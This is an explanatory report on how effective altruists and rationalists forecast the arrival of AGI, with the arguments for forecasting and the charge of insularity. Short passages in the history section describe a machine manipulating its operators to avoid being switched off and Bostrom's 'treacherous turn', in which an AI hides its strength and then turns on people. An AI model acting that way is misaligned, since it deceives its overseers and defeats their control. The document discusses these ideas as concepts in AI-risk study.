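# Effective altruists, rationalists and AI timelines: the criticisms and the replies

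## Effective altruism, rationalism and the idea of AGI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. The rationalist community is a network that grew up around the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet forum LessWrong. Its members try to reason better, and many fear that advanced AI could end in disaster. The two movements overlap, and this report uses "the community" to mean the people in these movements who work on AI or write about it. They were arguing about machines as capable as humans when most academics thought the subject was for cranks, and they produced many of the best-known forecasts of when such machines will arrive.

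### The two movements

Effective altruism goes back to a 1972 argument by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. He argued that just as a passer-by ought to ruin good clothes to save a drowning child, people who can afford it ought to give up larger comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which studies how much good charities do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate at least a tenth of their income. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, a column defending the movement, Singer recalled that the Oxford group had compared charities and found some to be hundreds of times more effective than others. If so, the choice of charity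 can matter far more than the size of the gift, which helps explain why an argument for generosity led to a movement concerned with calculation.

Richard Chappell, a University of Miami professor who supports EA, told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Standard, that the movement's three big causes are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and, most controversially, global catastrophic risk. AI falls under catastrophic risk, along with nuclear war and bioterrorism. The case for ranking it high relies on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing, so for a longtermist even a modest chance of it can outweigh a great deal of present suffering.

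An effective altruist can reject that reasoning and go on paying for malaria nets. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety". He said AI gets the most emphasis now, but global health and development has for years received much more money. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in Transformer, whose main funder is the largest EA-linked foundation, effective altruists make up a small part of the world's global health work but dominate the field of AI safety. The two statements are compatible because AI safety is a tiny field compared with global health.

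The effective altruism movement has no leader, and its members are young and fairly similar. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cite a 2024 survey in which members' average age was 32.4, 68.8% were men, 75% were white and 70% leaned left.

Yudkowsky worked on AI before he began teaching rationality. He already had an AI institute, now called MIRI, when he wrote a long series of blog posts between 2006 and 2012 on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. MIRI describes the posts as part of his effort to build a field. LessWrong, which opened in 2009, grew out of them. Its regulars hold that people should assign probabilities to their beliefs and revise those probabilities as evidence comes in. Many prominent AI safety researchers say his writings, including a very long Harry Potter fan fiction, led them to join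 the field.

EA starts from a claim about what people owe to others, and rationalism from a claim about how people should form beliefs. Someone can sign the giving pledge without having any opinion about AI, or read LessWrong for years without giving to charity. Both camps agree that preventing human extinction should be among the highest priorities, and EA-linked money has supported Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that by July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund almost $900,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $670,000. The two camps disagree about what to do. MIRI's staff now hold that the only reasonable response is to stop all AI development until somebody solves the safety problem. Many effective altruists have instead taken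 jobs at the leading AI companies because they believe the technology could do enormous good if someone makes it safe.

### What the forecasts are about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it, so two forecasters can give different years for AGI simply because they define it differently. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety specialists, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked about "human-level AI", defined as a system that can do roughly 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. Participants often objected to this definition and answered a different question that they preferred.

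Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it resembles a person. Daniel Filan, one of the interviewees, illustrated the difference by supposing that Google could hire an unlimited number of AI systems, each as capable as a human graduate. Google would soon run out of people to supervise them, and it would still need humans to build phones and maintain servers. Ryan Greenblatt considered the opposite case, in which AI transforms the world without closely resembling a person. He gave about a 40% chance that the first systems to automate most human labour would look much stupider than people in some ways and much smarter in others. Superintelligence is a stronger term than AGI or transformative AI, and means AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

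An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI or a similar system will arrive, usually given as a probability distribution over years. When a newspaper gives a single year, it is generally the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the system is as likely as not to exist. A forecaster with a median of 2035 can also see serious chances of arrival as early as 2029 and as late as 2060.

A person's p(doom) is the probability they put on AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Most of the 17 interviewees understood an existential catastrophe as Toby Ord does, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen even if everyone survived. Someone who counts only extinction will give a lower number than someone who uses this broader definition, even if both expect the same future. People who expect AGI soon do not necessarily have a high p(doom). Many people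 in the AI industry expect it soon and look forward to it.

### From Good to Bostrom

Fear of thinking machines is much older than either movement. lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline posted on LessWrong, starts with Samuel Butler, who in 1863 called for war to the death against machines, and then cites Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected that machines would at some stage take control. The community built on an argument by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers mostly date to 1965, argued for AI rather than warning against it, and began by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

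Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge (1993) quoted this condition in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but others often omit it. Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. This was one of the first published AI timelines, and it proved wrong. By 1970 he was asking for an association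 to study the safeguards, and he doubted that operators could simply cut the power, since a clever enough machine could influence who its operators were.

In the 1990s these ideas circulated on the mailing list of the extropians, a group of technological optimists, where Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both took part. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he concluded that such an AI would not share human values unless its makers solved a hard technical problem, now known as alignment, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

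The community was at first more cautious about dates than its later reputation suggests. The Singularity Institute told the public that it did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would occur. Its staff also suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that faster chips would not solve without new insight. That view is in tension with the many later forecasts from the same circles that extrapolate computing power.

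Nor did the community simply take over Good's "unquestionably". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the explosion as an open question about returns on investment, and used a nuclear reactor to explain it. In a reactor, physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce; the reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For AI, the corresponding number is how much further improvement each improvement in intelligence makes possible. Yudkowsky described three cases:

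- With *k* below 1 there is a fizzle. If performance grows only with the logarithm of effort, an AI that invests an amount of work *w* in itself gains log(*w*), then log(*w* + log(*w*)) once it reinvests the gain, and the sequence settles almost at once.
- With *k* slightly above 1, AI does a growing share of the world's thinking and economic growth speeds up by degrees, with some chance for people to react.
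- With *k* far above 1, the first AI to earn lasting returns on its own improvement rewrites its software or acquires more hardware, and pulls away before anyone has built a new chip factory.

He leaned towards an intelligence explosion, partly on evidence from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, though one would expect that if each gain in intelligence were far harder to achieve than the last. He called his summary of this evidence incredibly oversimplified. He also gave the date of an intelligence explosion as an example of something people would like to know but probably cannot.

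Bostrom, by then a professor at Oxford, brought the subject to a wider public. In a 2003 paper he had popularised the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach into them, including people, out of indifference rather than malice. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the field much of its vocabulary. In "perverse instantiation", a machine follows the letter of an instruction in a way that its makers would hate. In a "treacherous turn", an AI that has behaved well, or hidden its strength, acts against people once it is strong enough.

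A LessWrong exchange about the book's release date is a small example of the community's habits. In May 2013 a reader asked when the book would go on sale, and lukeprog replied with a 75% confidence interval, from 1 October 2013 to 1 April 2014. In September, with the publisher running late, he moved it to March 2014 to June 2015. The book appeared in July 2014, outside his first interval and inside the second. A 75% interval should miss about one time in four, so one miss is little evidence about his method, and judging it would take many such forecasts.

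Effective altruists took up AI risk over the same years. According to Singer, some members had begun working on catastrophes that could end the human species, and took seriously the possibility that a superintelligent AI would be one of them. Some went further and argued that the loss of all future generations would matter far more than any short-term concern. Not everyone in the movement liked the change. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told a reporter at an EA conference in October 2026 that he had found it "a little bit off-putting" when AI became a major cause, but had since decided he was wrong.

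### Who makes and pays for the forecasts

Six bodies come up again and again in the argument about timelines.

- Coefficient Giving, which bore the name Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder with links to EA. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gives through it, as Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, notes. By Transformer's count it put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI between January 2024 and about the time of its change of name.
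- METR is a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models and measures how long a task they can complete.
- Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on computing power, training costs and benchmark scores, and publishes the trends.
- The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to subject experts and to superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts.
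- The AI Futures Project, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo leads, writes detailed scenarios and timeline models, among them *AI 2027*.
- Metaculus is a public website that combines the predictions of anyone who cares to register one. At about the time of the *Big Picture* interviews, 154 of its users had a median of 2031 for human-level AI.

### Truth, process and influence

The dispute reached national politics in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other heads of AI companies called for slower development. The Trump administration, which wants American AI to go faster, blamed effective altruism for the alarm. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". For *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained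 a hostile memo by a Trump political adviser that had circulated in the White House.

These attacks combine several accusations that need different evidence. When Trump called the danger a hoax, he was claiming that the forecasts are false. The adviser portrayed effective altruists as fringe and cultish, which is a complaint about how they form their beliefs, and also wrote that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline", which is a complaint about its influence. Whether a forecast is true depends on what machines turn out to do, and when. Whether people formed their beliefs well depends on whether they checked the reasons for themselves, listened to critics and tracked their errors. Influence depends on who provides the money, who does the hiring and who gets a hearing from governments. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, an attack from the left, is largely about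 money and power, and most of that complaint would be no stronger or weaker if AGI came in 2130 rather than 2030.

The *Big Picture* interviews show how the answers can differ. All 17 specialists accepted, at least to some extent, that AI threatens humanity's existence. Yet when the interviewer asked what mistakes their own field had made, common replies were that it was too insular, relied too much on theoretical argument and had too little independent thought. They believed the conclusion and still found fault with the way their colleagues had reached it. (The sample was small and not representative, and nobody from MIRI, which many of them criticised, took part.)

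Rejecting a forecast only because of who made it is the genetic fallacy. But how a forecast was made is still relevant to whether it is true. Most people cannot check an argument about AGI themselves and must rely largely on the word of those who made it, so for them a badly made forecast deserves less weight, even if it later turns out to be right.

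## The community's case for forecasting AGI early

People in the community rarely claim to know when AGI will arrive. They defend forecasting it anyway by arguing that decisions about a large risk cannot wait for certainty, and that anyone who refuses to forecast still acts on some guess about the date. They add that critics can check a numerical forecast, unlike "some day" or "not soon". Yudkowsky in 2017 and Holden Karnofsky in 2021 made the best-known statements of this case, though they disagree about how much a forecast can achieve.

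### Acting without an alarm

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, and students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks the students stayed more from fear of looking foolish than from doubt about the smoke. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

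Yudkowsky argued that with AGI there will be smoke but no alarm, because people can always dispute what an impressive result means. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers learned mostly that a machine can play chess without much general intelligence. In his view, people who plan to start work on safety once AGI is plainly near will never get a clear signal to begin. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that if astronomers saw aliens on their way, due in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today.

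Yudkowsky's historical evidence is about experts who misjudged how soon their own inventions would arrive. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argues that "fifty years" means the speaker does not see how to do the thing, which feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. He once asked a panel of eminent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers, including a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. He concluded that experts who struggle to say what is impossible in two years have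 no basis for confidence about what is impossible in ten.

Wright and Fermi are hand-picked cases, and both were too pessimistic. I. J. Good, who expected an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, was too optimistic. These cases suggest that timing is hard to predict, which is all Yudkowsky needed, but they give no reason to think that AGI will come sooner than experts say. Yudkowsky wrote that confident predictions about timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. A reader replying to him illustrated this with a twenty-sided die that someone rolls until it shows a one. The expected wait is twenty rolls at the start and still twenty just before the one comes up.

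The AI researcher Oren Etzioni disagreed, arguing that there will be warning signs, which he called canaries, and ample time to act after they appear. A reply in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, an EA Forum discussion, was that if the last canary appears shortly before AGI, people should start worrying much earlier. Yudkowsky had allowed that it might one day become acceptable to say that AGI was ten years off, but he expected the dispute to continue even then. That is roughly the situation in 2026, as the quarrel between the heads of AI companies and the Trump administration shows.

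This argument supports acting under uncertainty, but it offers little support for forecasting. The LessWrong discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* includes the remark that Yudkowsky never seems to have made an official timeline prediction, though in 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare their position to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who could warn the United States about atomic weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first would be ready in six years.

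### Why state a number

*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, answers the idea that when timing is so hard to predict, silence is more honest than a percentage. It responds in particular to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had stressed how radically uncertain the future of AI is. The fallacy is to go from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". Someone who has no idea when AGI will come does not know that it is far away. A government that makes no plans for AGI before 2036 behaves just as it would if it had studied the matter and found the chance negligible.

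Stating the chance as a number lets other people examine it. "AGI could come fairly soon" is compatible with any outcome, but a forecast of 10% by 2036 can be scored. One could, for example, square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if AGI arrives by then and 0 if it does not. The forecaster's penalty would be 0.81 if AGI arrives and 0.01 if it does not. One result is weak evidence of anybody's skill, though, and today's voters can't wait to see whether a forecast for 2060 was right. For long-range forecasts, the more practical benefit is that a critic can ask which assumption produced the number, change it, and see how the forecast changes.

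Some people object to putting any probability on AGI's arrival, because they think probability is for well-behaved processes that repeat, and AGI will arrive once or never. The same objection applies to the chance that people will land on Mars before 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* replies to it. One standard answer is that a forecaster's one-off predictions can be checked as a group, since about a tenth of the events that a good forecaster rates at 10% should happen. Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, would do without such numbers. He would have people propose ideas, criticise them at a length that suits the importance of the decision, and act on the idea that best survives. But a forecast with its assumptions written out is well suited to that kind of criticism, so his objection has more force against a percentage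 that nobody can trace to an argument.

Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when he published his own percentages. Karnofsky (2021), in *AI Timelines*, defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". He had in mind systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He based his estimate on several others:

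| Estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's own, for transformative AI | more than 10% | about 50% | about 67% |
| Survey of AI researchers, for human-level machine intelligence | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| "Biological anchors", from the cost of training an AI as large as a human brain | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| "Semi-informative priors", from the length and scale of past efforts, for AGI | 8% | 13% | 20% |

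The forecasts in the table are not all about the same thing, and researchers who answered a differently worded survey question gave much later dates. Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, pointed out that it had produced both the biological anchors and the semi-informative priors.

His figures seemed bolder then than they do now. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalled in her first Substack post that a writer in 2016 had needed 8,500 words to defend a chance of more than 10% by 2036. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the dates now discussed fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

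### A question without a field

Karnofsky expected many readers to follow his reasoning and still feel uneasy because it lacked the backing of an established academic field. He granted most of this complaint, writing that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, and that he had at times felt it was a story clever people were telling themselves about their place in history. No expert consensus supported or contradicted his forecasts.

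Part of Karnofsky's answer was that no single field covers the question. Forecasting transformative AI requires comparing AI models with brains, extrapolating the cost of training, and judging whether an economy can grow many times faster than it does now. That takes some neuroscience, economics and history as well as computer science. He did not think AI researchers should have the last word, because building a technology doesn't make someone good at forecasting it. He compared relying on them alone to asking solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. He doubted that AI forecasting would ever look like a normal academic discipline, and thought it closer to predicting an election than to political science.

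He then disputed the sceptic's conclusion that people should ignore the subject until hundreds or thousands of experts have debated it and agreed. A field could take decades to form, and transformative AI might arrive first. He asked readers to imagine that greenhouse gas emissions had only recently begun to rise and that climate science did not yet exist. Waiting for climate scientists to appear before cutting emissions would be a bad mistake.

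Karnofsky also thought that publishing was the best way to find out whether he was wrong. When he and his colleagues first took their ideas to AI researchers and economists, the ideas were too vague to refute. So Open Philanthropy wrote long technical reports and paid outside experts to review most of them. He hoped that a more prominent hypothesis would draw in the best critics if they were still staying away because the subject seemed silly to them. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an exercise in deliberate criticism, found his probabilities reasonable in light of the reports behind them. It checked how he summarised the reports, so it could have missed mistakes in the reports themselves.

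Karnofsky did not weigh one drawback of inviting criticism this way in the essay. An influential hypothesis attracts money and careers as well as critics, and if it is false, the money and work are wasted until somebody refutes it. He did openly accept another risk, writing that it is "OK to be at some risk of self-delusion and insularity" for the sake of acting rightly when it matters most.

### The burden of proof

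A forecast of transformative AI this century sounds wild, and many people feel that wild claims need extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, tried to quantify that feeling. He suggested that people who call a claim too wild have in mind some simple way of looking at the world that makes the claim very unlikely before anyone examines the details. That view gives a starting probability, and the burden of proof is the gap between that probability and the claim.

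The starting point that had troubled Karnofsky most treats this century as one picked at random. He put the chance that this is the most important century in history at 15–30%. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a century picked at random has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky replied that this century is visibly unusual. The world economy, for example, has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. When he started instead from a 10% chance that people will found a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation within the next hundred centuries, he got about 1 in 1,000 for any one of them. He admitted that this was still roughly a hundred times lower than his own figure, so he still had to justify the difference.

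The gap is much smaller if the starting point is the history of AI. The semi-informative priors report builds on the old puzzle of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the past *n* days. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, the simplest, puts the chance of a first exception at 1/(*n* + 2). If we count 65 years of failure to build AGI from 1956 to 2021, the rule gives a 1/67 chance, or about 1.5%, of success in the next year. After 5,000 years of failure, it would give 0.02%. People have not been trying to build AGI for long, so their failure so far is weak evidence that they will go on failing. The report uses more elaborate methods and estimates a 1% to 18% chance of AGI by 2036.

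Karnofsky said he was especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier because rich economies were growing slowly, with no sign of the acceleration one might expect before a transformation. He gave less weight to the complaint that enthusiasts have always said AI was just around the corner. Expectations were probably too high between 1956 and 1973, but after that few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

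Karnofsky's last complaint was that these objections are too general. Some people, at some time, will presumably live in the most important century, and if they dismissed every such claim, they would miss it. But by his own account, most people who claim that their cause has global or galactic stakes must be wrong, so dismissing such claims would be right nearly every time. To show that it is a bad habit, he needs an expected-value argument that the rare miss would do more harm than all the correct dismissals prevent.

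### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives within ten years. If it arrives and nobody has prepared, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs $20 trillion. A programme of preparation costing $10 billion would cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 8%. Its expected benefit is

0.10 × 0.02 × $20 trillion = $40 billion,

or four times its cost. AGI will probably not arrive in those ten years, in which case the money will have prevented nothing, as is true of fire insurance in most years. The sum does not depend on longtermism, because it counts no future generations.

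More generally, preparation is worth its cost *C* when *p* × *r* × *L* exceeds *C*. Here *p* is the chance that AGI arrives, *r* is the amount by which preparation lowers the chance of disaster if it does, and *L* is the loss. With the figures above, the two sides are equal when *p* is 2.5%. An official who accepts the other figures and still refuses to pay is acting on an implicit forecast that the chance of AGI is below 2.5%, even if they would never name a figure. But an official who refuses because they think the programme would not work reveals nothing about their timeline.

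The example does not show that 10% is right. At 1%, the bottom of the semi-informative range for 2036, the expected benefit would drop to $4 billion and the programme would be a waste of money. The example also does not favour any particular policy. If the programme cut the risk only from 10% to 9.9%, the benefit would be $2 billion, and a programme that made disaster more likely would do harm whatever it cost. The same money might do more good against pandemics, or against AI risk if the government waited two years and learned something first.

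Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, questioned whether even an accurate forecast of AGI would predict when the dangers of superintelligence will appear. He suggested that AI could meet a forecaster's definition of AGI without changing the world faster than people can adapt. If so, the 10% chance of disaster is too high, and there is less risk for preparation to reduce.

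### Tiny chances and huge stakes

The best-known objection to this kind of reasoning is that a large enough *L* can make up for almost any *p*. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined. In the thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a benefit so large that handing it over seems worthwhile even if there is only a minuscule chance he is telling the truth. Bram Cohen, the creator of BitTorrent, drew the comparison with AI in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*. In his version, con artists claim to be aliens in need of help, and he pointed out that a society that paid them all would soon have nothing left.

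In the worked example, a one-in-a-billion chance of AGI would justify spending only $400. To justify $10 billion, the loss would have to be 25 million times larger. Longtermists who count everyone who might ever live can estimate losses that large, but then almost any story about extinction could justify spending a fortune.

The usual reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging is that nobody is asking for action on a one-in-a-billion chance. Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* contrasts a probability of 1%, where ordinary expected-value calculations work well, with the astronomically small ones in the thought experiment. Karnofsky's figure for 2036 was above 10%. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an EA Forum post, put the chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years at 50%. People also act on much smaller chances without anyone calling it Pascal's mugging. *Most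 small probabilities aren't pascalian*, another EA Forum post, gives the examples of engineers who inspect structures that would probably have stood anyway, and voters whose ballots have perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of deciding an election. *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response* (Wiblin, 2015) adds the example of a researcher who might help to cure malaria.

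The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks that this reply, when it relies on a high p(doom), addresses the wrong probability, because what matters is the probability that your own action averts the disaster. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagined that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger offers to fix the toss in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, yet you should keep your wallet, because the chance that paying him would make a difference is negligible. Cohen had meant much the same. He mainly doubted that dedicated safety groups would achieve anything, and he preferred that people who worry about AI safety work on actual AI.

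On the invented figures, the whole $10 billion programme has a 1 in 500 chance of averting a disaster, since AGI must arrive and the programme must then make the difference. A donor who gives $10,000, a millionth of the cost, has a chance of about 1 in 500 million. The donation is still worth four times its cost if the programme works as described, because the donor, like a voter, contributes a small share to something with a real chance of succeeding. But if the programme does nothing, the donor is in the position of the man with the wallet, however likely AGI is.

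Thornley believes that the chance of making a difference is high enough. He argues that the situation is unsettled and that almost anyone is at most about four steps of acquaintance away from a president or the head of an AI company. A commenter on his post replied that work with a small chance of averting doom also has a small chance of causing it. The commenter wrote that most people in AI safety think some of the field's respected projects make catastrophe more likely, but that they disagree about which ones.

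## The charge of insularity

Karnofsky admitted in 2021 that the people discussing transformative AI were few, similar to one another and insular. Critics think this makes their forecasts less reliable. If people read the same posts, work for one another and trust the same few people, then fifty of them agreeing on a date may be little better evidence than two. This can be true even if everyone involved is intelligent and honest and the date turns out to be right.

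### How a closed circle could distort a forecast

Transformer describes AI safety as a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members post on the same forum, rely on the same donors and often live with and date one another. They hear the same arguments from the same friends, so if one of those arguments is flawed, they will probably all miss the flaw.

They may also defer, adopting another person's estimate because of who holds it, without checking the reasons. Newcomers can pick up this habit. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that people in reading groups may skim the texts and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Some believe the conclusions even though they notice that they are confused.

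Deference is often sensible, as when patients defer to their doctors, but it causes problems when people count deferred opinions as independent evidence. Suppose a respected researcher expects AGI in 2035, and nine colleagues who had no firm view adopt her date. A survey then finds ten people who expect AGI in 2035. The researcher takes the other nine answers as confirmation, and she and her colleagues all grow more confident without any new evidence about AI.

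People can count a report twice in the same way. Karnofsky's own 2021 estimate drew on the biological anchors report, which he listed beside it, so the two are not separate evidence for a date around 2055 or 2060. The report was also very sensitive to its assumptions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the report's median year as 2040 on aggressive assumptions and 2090 on conservative ones. An error in those assumptions would carry over to every estimate that relied on the report.

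Finally, a group's average forecast can change because people leave. Imagine five members who expect AGI in 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2060, an average of 2042. The one who expects 2060 gets tired of being the odd one out and leaves. The average falls to about 2037, and the gap between the earliest and latest dates shrinks from thirty years to fifteen. To an outsider, the group now seems to expect AGI sooner and to agree more, although nobody has changed their mind. People who find short timelines silly are also unlikely to join. But a group that drove out its enthusiasts would drift towards later dates, and academic computer science may have been such a group for many years.

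### What fifty forecasts are worth

There is a standard formula for how much information a group loses when its members make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* people forecast the date of AGI, and each one's error has the same typical size, σ. Let *r* be the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if one person's error tells you nothing about another's, and 1 if everyone makes the same error. The variance of the error in the group's average is then

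σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

For *m* independent forecasters it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasts that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For fifty forecasters who are each typically ten years out, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Independent forecasts that fifty are worth | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
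| 0 | 50 | 1.4 years |
| 0.1 | about 8.5 | 3.4 years |
| 0.5 | about 2 | 7.1 years |

These correlations are illustrative. Measuring *r* for the community would require a long record of its forecasts on questions that have resolved, which forecasts of AGI can't provide.

Adding more people of the same kind hardly helps. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r*, so when *r* is 0.5, even a million forecasters are worth no more than two independent ones. Five equally good forecasters with uncorrelated errors would be worth more than the fifty.

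The formula is about errors, though, and people can agree for good reasons. Fifty people who read the same accurate thermometer will all report the same correct temperature. A high correlation also doesn't mean a forecast is too early, since the shared error could just as well make it too late. A critic who thinks the community's dates are too early needs a further argument, such as one about who joins the community or which forecasts attract money.

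### Studies from outside

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published an academic study of the community, "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Ahmed, who had earlier worked mainly on technology in China, explained how the study came about in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she kept noticing a "tightly clustered community" at AI events. When the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began funding it in 2022, she wanted to see what effect the money would have.

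The group worked at Princeton CITP, a university centre, which lists the four sites they studied as web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes their method as ethnography. They watched how people behaved on the forums and forecasting platforms and in the competitions, and concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share both their values and their ways of deciding what is true.

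The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers posted on the same forums. At every stage, the people who give the student reasons for this career also set the standards for judging those reasons.

Ahmed and her colleagues include forecasting on the list because they see it as one of the activities that hold the community together, and they think these activities reinforce one another. For example, a forecast of AGI within a decade can lead someone to change career, and that person then has a stake in the subject and may start forecasting too. This would give the community a reason to keep forecasting even if nobody could do it well. It doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong, and the study did not test their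 accuracy.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* highlights the study's observations that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. Ahmed's anecdotes are more mixed. She kept meeting people in EA-branded clothing who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. So people can belong without believing everything, though those who stay because of their friends also have a reason to keep quiet about their doubts.

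Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so their paper doesn't show whether AI safety is unusually closed. Roytburg and Miller offer a partial comparison in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They took 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keyword into AI safety and AI ethics (the study of present harms such as biased software), and mapped who had written with whom. Overall, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Safety researchers worked with other safety researchers 73.5% of the time, and ethics researchers worked with other ethics researchers 68.2% of the time. Many of the community's academic critics work in AI ethics, which is nearly as closed as AI safety.

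The separation is incomplete, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and forum posts, where much of the argument about timelines takes place. Many of the safety researchers they studied may have no connection with effective altruism.

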